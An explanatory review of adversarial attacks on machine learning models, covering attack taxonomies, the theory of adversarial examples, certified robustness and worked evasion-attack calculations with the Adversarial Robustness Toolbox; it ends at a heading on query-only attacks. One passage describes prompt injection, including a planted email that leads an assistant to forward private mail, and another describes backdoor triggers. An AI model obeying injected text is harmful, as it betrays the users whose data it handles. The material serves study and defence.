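# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: techniques, practical harms and simulations with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

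## What adversarial attacks are and how they are classified

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine learning model's inputs, training data or query interface that makes the model err or reveal information. The most familiar kind changes the input. In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*, Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels them, using scenes from a public self-driving dataset. The detector found cars, traffic lights and pedestrians in the unaltered photograph. The team then changed the pixel values by amounts computed to increase the detector's error. After one attack method, the detector found nothing or mislabelled what it found. After two others, it missed objects and labelled a car as a cat. The change was visible as noise,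 which was heavier at the attack software's default strength than at the lower strength the team set by hand.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Some definitions are narrower. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires a natural-looking input that differs only slightly from a real one, and in the striking cases a person can't tell the two apart. The general definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) doesn't limit the size of the change. This makes sense for malware, because an attacker can rewrite as much of a malicious program as he likes, provided that it still does its damage and evades the scanner. The wider definition also suits a discussion of harm better, since an attacker who wants to fool a camera doesn't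 have to make subtle changes.

### Outputs, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes how these logits lead to an answer. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The classifier then picks the class with the largest number. For example, if the logits for car, truck and cat are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the answer is "car".

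A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the correct class is "car" and the model gives it a probability of 0.67, the loss is about 0.4; if that probability dropped to 0.09, the loss would be about 2.4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

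An object detector does this many times over. It produces a set of candidate boxes, each with a position and a score for every class, and the software around it discards the boxes whose scores are too low. An attack can therefore cause more kinds of error than it can in a classifier. The box around a car can fall below the cut-off and disappear, stay in place with the wrong label, or drift off the car, and a new box can appear on empty road. However, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a detector is harder to fool than a classifier, because the attack has to work on several boxes of different sizes at once.

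### The families of attack

That last work, AI 100-2, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current taxonomy of the field, published in March 2025. It is easiest to understand by starting with which part of the system the attacker acts on.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, as in the street scene. Researchers have built evasion attacks on models that process images, speech, text and video, and on malware scanners and network monitoring. Attackers have less freedom outside images and sound, because an altered sentence has to keep its meaning and an altered program has to run. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images, when applied unchanged to network traffic, tend to produce inputs that could not exist.

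A poisoning attack comes earlier and changes the data or process used to train a model. The attacker may add or alter training samples, or may tamper with the model directly. Direct tampering is a particular worry in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and any one of them can send a malicious update. Some poisoning attacks degrade the model on all inputs, making it unusable, while others change its output on only a few chosen inputs. The attacker doesn't always control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing service, but the service's own tools label it as malicious or not. Attacks that work without control of the labels are called "clean-label" attacks.

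A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the original 2017 demonstration, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. The attacker normally has to act twice, once during training and again later to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues count backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

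Someone who can only query a model and see its answers can still learn about the model or its training data. Model extraction uses the answers to copy the model's behaviour or parameters. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data, which can be damaging on its own. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, knowing that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs a typical member of a class in the training data, such as a face that resembles the people in that class, but does not necessarily recover an actual record.

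Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. It works because developers' instructions and outside material reach the model through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in a web page, document or email that the system will process for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that a planted message could cause to forward private mail to the attacker. If the model also controls tools, an injected instruction may cause the system to run the attacker's code.

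The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the open-source library Ahmed's team used to run its attacks, classifies attacks by technique. The project page, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Vassilev and colleagues instead separate predictive models from generative ones, then sort attacks by what the attacker wants to break: availability (the system stops being usable), integrity (it gives the outputs the attacker wants) or privacy. For generative models they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. One technique can therefore fall under several aims.

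| Family | What the attacker touches | Place in NIST AI 100-2 | Category in ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Input of a finished model | Integrity | Evasion |
| Poisoning, including backdoors | Training data or process | Mostly availability and integrity | Poisoning |
| Model extraction | Query interface | Privacy, of the model | Extraction |
| Membership inference | Query interface | Privacy, of the data | Inference |
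| Model inversion | Query interface | Privacy, under data reconstruction | Inference |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | All four aims, generative models only | None |

Two differences between the NIST and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) classifications matter in practice. NIST treats model extraction, or stealing a model, as a breach of privacy, alongside leaked training data, while ART gives it a separate category. ART's documentation also lists no module for prompt injection, so a team that tests a chatbot with ART alone will leave out the main attack specific to chatbots.

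### The threat model

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Attacks can be classified by goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance. If C(x) is the class a model gives to input x, and x′ is the altered input, the untargeted attacker wants C(x′) ≠ C(x) and the targeted attacker wants C(x′) = y for a chosen y. Ahmed and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the street scenes, so the car's new label, "cat", was not chosen in advance. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's stated result, depends heavily on whether the attack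 is targeted. For an object detector, it also depends on whether success means removing one bounding box or all of them. Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that the misread road sign is a favourite scenario in the literature, although real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, which are needed to compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can see only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. An attacker who can see the outputs can send many slightly different inputs and work out which changes help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker without access to the outputs can use a transfer attack, which is built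 on a substitute model and then used against the target. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. In grey-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. The Infosys team had white-box access because it attacked a detector that anyone can download. Someone targeting a particular car would usually have to query that car's model, transfer an attack to it, or extract a copy first.

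Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Researchers who study attacks on images commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can edit the pixels directly. To do this to a car on the road, an attacker would have to break into the car's computer between the camera and the model, and someone with that access might have simpler ways to cause harm. Most attackers could change only the scene in front of the car, and distance, angle, light and the camera itself would all alter any pattern they add before it reaches the model.

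### Norms and budgets

For attacks that edit pixels, experimenters limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε. Carlini and colleagues formally define x′ as a valid adversarial example if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy, and accuracy on inputs attacked within the budget is called robust accuracy.

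The distance is usually measured with one of three norms. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A greyscale image of four pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shows how much the three can differ.

| Image | Pixel values | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
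| Original | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | | | |
| One pixel changed a lot | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Every pixel changed a little | 0.30, 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first change is smaller when measured by L0, but the second is smaller by L2 and L∞. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.10 may make only the second. Budgets in different norms aren't comparable, because shifting every value by the same amount gives a larger L2 size in a larger image but the same L∞ size. For example, a shift of 0.1 in all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of about 39.

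Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget set on a scale of 0 to 1 can be converted to these levels by multiplying it by 255. ART's default of 0.3 for the attacks on the street scenes comes to 76.5 levels, and the 0.1 that the Infosys team set by hand comes to 25.5. A common L∞ budget in image benchmarks is 8 levels, or about 0.031. At that budget, a mid-grey pixel at 128 can move to between 120 and 136, which is hard to notice. At 0.3 it can move to between 52 and 204, from dark grey to light grey. The "small" changes in the street scenes were therefore about three times the benchmark budget at the hand-set strength and nearly ten times at the default. Nicolae and colleagues allow for images on either scale, which can lead to mistakes. If a budget of 0.3 is applied to values from 0 to 255, it allows a change of less than a third of one level, which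 is practically no attack.

Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded attacker a "highly limited" representation of real threats, and they acknowledge that a model that resists such attacks may still fall to others. But they say a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This is persuasive when the realistic attacker can make larger changes, but less so when the attacker can't alter the pixels directly, as on a road. A pattern that works at full precision in a stored file may no longer work once it is printed and captured by a camera from a distance. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

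### Early work

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of adversarial attacks to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but the first modern attacks came in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied the linear classifiers in spam filters. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) recounts that work of that period showed a limited number of well-chosen changes to an email could get it past such a filter. In 2013 two groups independently began using gradients. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy 2017), used them to get malicious PDF files past detectors and, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, to make a classifier take an obvious handwritten 3 for a 7. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found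 that deep networks for image recognition failed in the same way, under changes that people could not see, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also found that the same altered image often fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data. Deep networks got most of the blame, but Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), considered this unfair because linear classifiers have the same problem.

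In order from most to least controlled, the evidence on how much harm these attacks can do comes from mathematics, experiments on stored data, driving simulators, road tests, and incident records and surveys.

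## What mathematics shows about why small changes work

### The linear argument

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts with this model because a few lines of algebra give the best possible attack on it. If x is the image, w the list of weights and η the change, the new score is w·x + w·η, so the attack adds w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n values with a mean absolute weight of m.

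A larger image gives the attacker more values to change without making any single change more visible. For a linear model with a 224-by-224 colour image, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and the common benchmark budget of 8/255, the attack moves the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or about 4.7. If the score is a logit, that multiplies the odds of the class by about 110. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because most of its contributions cancel out. If the weights all have the same absolute size and each value moves up or down at random, the score typically moves by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less.

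In the paper's test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after a change of 0.25 to each pixel value. The paper argues that deep networks are close to linear, because designers favour components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. As evidence, it reports that the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in a single step computed from the gradient, made one deep network misread 89.4% of test digits.

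*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the basic assumption of the linear account. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. On a strict reading of the account, an image and its one-step adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the attack direction crossed more regions than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. That seems right for the strict version, but a score can still climb fairly steadily as the image crosses many regions, and single-step attacks wouldn't work so well if the slope at the original image were a poor guide.

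The argument's bigger gap is that it doesn't explain the size of the weights. If an image were enlarged by replacing each pixel with four copies, a classifier could divide each weight by four and be no easier to fool. Something about training must therefore explain why the absolute values of the weights have such a large sum.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the explanation in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Some useful features fail this second test. Standard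 training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a model will learn these fragile features even if people can't see them.

To test this, the team chose a new class for each training image, changed the image slightly until an ordinary trained model assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new model on this data, which looked entirely mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version they picked the new class at random, and in the other they gave every image of a given class the same new label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

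| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new models must have learned something real from the tiny changes. The account also explains transfer attacks, since models trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled data, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another model.

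Gabriel Goh objected to this after he found that a little information from the visible features leaks into the randomly relabelled set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed-label version largely answers his objection, because its visible features point to the wrong class. A model that relied on them would do worse on the real test, yet accuracy was still well above chance. Preetum Nakkiran raised a harder problem by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new model can't learn anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of the vulnerability. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also points to other causes, because it shows that adversarial examples exist for networks with random weights,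 which haven't learned any features from data.

More recent work looks at how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the finding that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The features have to share directions inside the network, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. The paper presents this as at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The two accounts may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the researchers chose which features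 were fragile. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly those features, so it had fewer to store.

### Geometry in high dimensions

Other researchers have tried to show that adversarial examples would exist however a model was trained. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied artificial data on two concentric spheres. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits the average distance from a data point to the nearest mistake. If the dimension is high enough, even a model with a low error rate makes mistakes close to most points.

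Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general version. If a classifier assigns no more than half of a sphere to the class "cat", the other classes cover at least half, and in high dimensions almost every point on the sphere is close to any region that large. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, only 50.5% of the surface lies in a given hemisphere or within 0.01 of it. On a sphere in 150,528 dimensions, the figure is at least 99.96%. A tiny change would then be enough to move nearly every cat image into another class.

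Real images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, because every value runs from 0 to 1. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a theorem for the cube, but it requires each class to be reasonably spread out. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 means perfectly uniform. In the version in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), the chance that a random image is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, is at least 1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε). If U is 1, more than 99% of images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. But if the images of a class use only half the range of each of their 150,528 values, U is at least 2^150,528. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, which is equivalent to changing every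 value by 0.47, so the theorem has no practical use for such a class.

The argument therefore depends on how concentrated real image classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and measured the share of the space that each class occupied at each size. That share fell exponentially as resolution rose, which contradicts the assumption behind most of the geometric theorems. Yet attacks still got easier. Forcing a particular wrong answer was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong answer, and the gap narrowed as the images grew.

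Shafahi and colleagues had already found a similar split when they enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that this makes no real difference to the best possible classifier, but ordinary trained classifiers became much easier to fool. CIFAR-10 photographs were also far more vulnerable than enlarged digits of nearly the same dimension, so image complexity matters too. Geometry alone is therefore a weak explanation for practical attacks, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a warning rather than a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes mainly from the data and its geometry or from the design of the networks.

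### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Making a model robust could lower its accuracy if some of that accuracy comes from fragile features. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens for one artificial kind of data. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99% of the time.

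An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, here 0.06, shifts the mean of the weak features from one side of zero to the other. Their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time, while the strong feature has hardly moved. When the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, a classifier should use the weak features on clean data and the strong one under attack, but it has no way to distinguish the two cases. Tsipras and colleagues show that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the distribution of the data.

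*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these aren't proper adversarial examples. When the strong feature was already wrong, every feature points to the other class after the attack, so a classifier is arguably right to switch its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) uses evidence from real images instead. Images of different classes that lie very close together were too rare to appear in the benchmark test sets it measured, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on those sets. It concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

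That is a good answer to the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable for images. But the trade-off still appears in practice. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs once there was plenty of data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case that reconciles the two, in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training produces an accurate and fragile one.

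### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated distance of a particular image will alter the model's answer. The best-known way to obtain one for a large network is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method a firm mathematical basis. The method builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

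Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. The answer can't change within an L2 radius of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof finds the worst case. Altering the image moves the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the right answer on 99% of the copies, the one that fails after the smallest move has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the centre must move 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16 before half the copies are on the wrong side. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, and Cohen and colleagues show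 that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values, it allows a change of about 0.003 each, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attack in the linear example, which changes each value by 8 steps, has an L2 size of about 12, about ten times the certified radius. In the 2019 ImageNet results, certified accuracy fell quickly as the radius grew. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model both classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

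| L2 radius | Same radius spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise gives a larger radius but blurs the image, which lowers clean accuracy. Smoothing is also slow. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Predictions without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The method gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this deliberately.

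Work in 2025 and 2026 has improved accuracy and speed. One approach uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the cleaned images differ from real ones in ways that make the classifier less accurate. They trained the classifier on the worst of these differences and report the best certified L2 results up to then on three benchmarks, including ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

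The main alternative uses a network's Lipschitz constant instead of random noise. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a two-class score is 3 and K is 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can bring the score to zero. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that such a certificate takes a single run of the network. It is also certain rather than highly probable. Finding a K that isn't far too large is difficult, because the simple method multiplies the constants of all the layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network mostly from operations that preserve distances, which keeps the product at 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters, while theirs reached between one and two billion. On ImageNet it improved certified accuracy by up to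 8% over earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1. That radius is still small, since a change of size 1 spread evenly across a 224-by-224 image moves each colour value by less than one step.

### Stickers, lighting and rotation

All these certificates cover only changes that are small in a chosen norm, and many changes on a road are large by that measure. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 43, or 37 times the radius in the worked example. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 also far exceeds that radius. If a sign turns by a few degrees, its edges fall on different pixels, and some of those may go from nearly black to nearly white even though a driver would hardly notice the turn. In each case the certificate doesn't show whether the model will classify the changed image correctly.

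*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the general point in its title. Tsipras and colleagues note that researchers have also studied rotations, shifts and smooth distortions, and that the right set of changes depends on the application. For a car's camera, someone would have to decide which stickers, angles and lighting conditions to include before anyone could prove a guarantee about them.

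## How evasion attacks compute their changes

Most evasion attacks look either for the change within a fixed perturbation budget that raises the model's loss the most, or for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The method depends on whether the attacker can get the model's gradients, its class probabilities or only its final answer.

A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Its score is s = w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −3, 1) and b = 0.3, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns that score into the probability of class 1. For the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4 and the probability is 0.60. The model predicts class 1 whenever the score is above zero, so an attacker has to lower the score below zero to change the prediction.

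### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) assumes that the loss is roughly linear near the original input. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive it from this assumption. For a nearby input x′, the loss is about L(x) + ∇L(x)·(x′ − x), where ∇L is the gradient. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the best change is then the same as for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights:

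x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. In the example, the loss for class 1 is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and its gradient is −(1 − 0.60) × w, or about (−0.80, 1.20, −0.40). With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.2). The score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the predicted class changes. The third value moved as far as the second, even though its weight is a third as large, because FGSM ignores the sizes of the gradient entries.

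A targeted attacker computes the loss for the class they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For an L2 budget, the step is the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. In the example, an L2 budget of 0.1 isn't enough because it lowers the score only to 0.03. The successful L∞ attack had an L2 size of 0.17.

FGSM needs one gradient per image, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Nicolae and colleagues note that this makes it popular for training on adversarial examples, which requires many of them. They also describe a version in ART that tries increasing strengths until one works. With increments of 0.01, it would stop at 0.07 in the example, close to the true minimum of 0.4/6, or 0.067. In a deep network, the gradient may change direction before the input has moved by ε, so a single long step can miss an adversarial example that several shorter ones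 would find.

### Repeated steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes a short step of size α, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats:

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))).

Π stands for projection. Under an L∞ budget, it brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to a distance of ε. The software also clips each value to the valid pixel range. The example below uses α = 0.04 and ε = 0.1.

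| Step | Input | Largest change | Score | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.30) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.26) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48, 0.22) | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.48 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The input crosses the boundary at step 2, with a change of 0.08. A third step would take the change to 0.12, so the projection brings it back to 0.10, and BIM ends at the same point as FGSM. Repeated steps gain nothing over FGSM's single step here because the signs of a linear model's gradient are the same everywhere. In a deep network the signs vary with the input, and BIM can adjust its direction at each step.

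Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same formula as BIM, and published descriptions disagree about how the two methods differ. Nicolae and colleagues write that the main difference is that PGD projects onto the budget after each step, and Ahmed and colleagues repeat that sentence in the Infosys study. But Nicolae and colleagues also describe BIM as projecting after each step in the same paper, and report that ART implements BIM as PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start. Yan and Yin give one formula for both methods, but say the difference is that PGD keeps pixel values in the valid range.

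The difference is clearer in the code of CleverHans, another open-source attack library. A single class runs BIM when the random start is switched off and the PGD that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 when it is switched on. A random start begins the search at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. This helps when the loss is flat or uneven around the original, and an attacker can run the search from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. It makes no difference in the three-input example, because every start leads to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) if the search runs long enough.

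PGD and BIM are nearly the same in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). According to ART's current documentation, PGD in *art.attacks.evasion* has zero random starts by default, while BIM has no setting for random starts or for the norm. Anyone who runs ART's PGD with its default settings is therefore running BIM. CleverHans has the random start on by default, so a result labelled "PGD" can come from either algorithm, depending on the library.

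In the Infosys tests on street scenes, Ahmed and colleagues ran PGD and BIM with a hand-set budget of 0.1, 100 steps and no random starts. The only difference in the listed settings was the step size, 0.1 for PGD and 0.05 for BIM, so the tests compared two step sizes and can't show which method is better. With a step as large as the budget, a pixel value can only be at its original level or 0.1 above or below it, unless it reaches the limit of the valid range. The smaller step also allows values halfway between.

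Each step requires computing one gradient, so a run at ART's default of 100 steps takes 100 times as much computation as FGSM. Ten random starts would raise that to 1,000 times.

### The shortest change

DeepFool looks for the nearest point, measured in L2, at which the model's answer changes. For a linear model, this point can be computed exactly. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the shortest path to it runs parallel to the weight vector and has length |s|/‖w‖₂. In the example, this length is 0.4/√14, or 0.107. The change is −(0.4/14) × w, which gives the input (0.443, 0.486, 0.271) and a score of zero. This change is about a quarter smaller than BIM's first successful one, which had an L2 size of 0.139.

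With several classes and a curved boundary, the algorithm repeats this calculation. Let Z_k be the logit of class k and C the original class. At each step DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class as

|Z_k − Z_C| / ‖∇Z_k − ∇Z_C‖₂,

picks the class with the smallest distance and moves the input to the estimated boundary. It stops when the answer changes. The result often lies exactly on the boundary, so the last operation multiplies the whole change by slightly more than 1 to push the input across. ART's default is 1.000001. Each step needs a gradient for every class under consideration, and ART limits these to the ten most likely classes. DeepFool can't aim for a chosen class. As a measurement it is useful for exactly that reason, since it estimates how far an image is from any mistake.

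The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack turns the same aim into an optimisation problem that also works for targeted attacks. For a chosen class y, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max over i ≠ y of Z_i(x′) − Z_y(x′) + κ, 0).

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is positive until the logit of class y exceeds all others by at least κ, and then it is zero. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. If c is too small, the sum is lowest when the image is nearly unaltered, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimiser may produce a bigger change than it needs to. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works.

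For an untargeted attack on the example with κ = 0, the second term is c times the score, as long as the score is positive. At c = 0.01, ART's starting value, the minimum is at an L2 change of 0.019, where the score is still 0.33. Once c is above about 0.057, the minimum lies on the decision boundary at a change of 0.107, which matches DeepFool's result. Setting κ = 1 adds a safety margin. The input becomes (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), with a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, but the change grows to 0.37.

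The attack uses logits because a gradient computed from probabilities can become zero. In the logistic model, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p. If the score is 20, this factor is about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic may round it to zero. FGSM then has no gradient signs to use, although the gradient of the logits is as large as before.

Nicolae and colleagues explain that the attack converts each pixel value to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so the optimiser can change it freely without producing an invalid image. They add that ART chooses the length of each step by trying several, whereas the original code used a standard optimiser called Adam. By default, ART tries up to ten values of c with up to ten iterations each, so attacking one image can take about 100 gradient calculations and even more forward passes. The ART documentation recommends the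 attack as one of the primary ones for evaluating a defence.

### Attacks that use only queries

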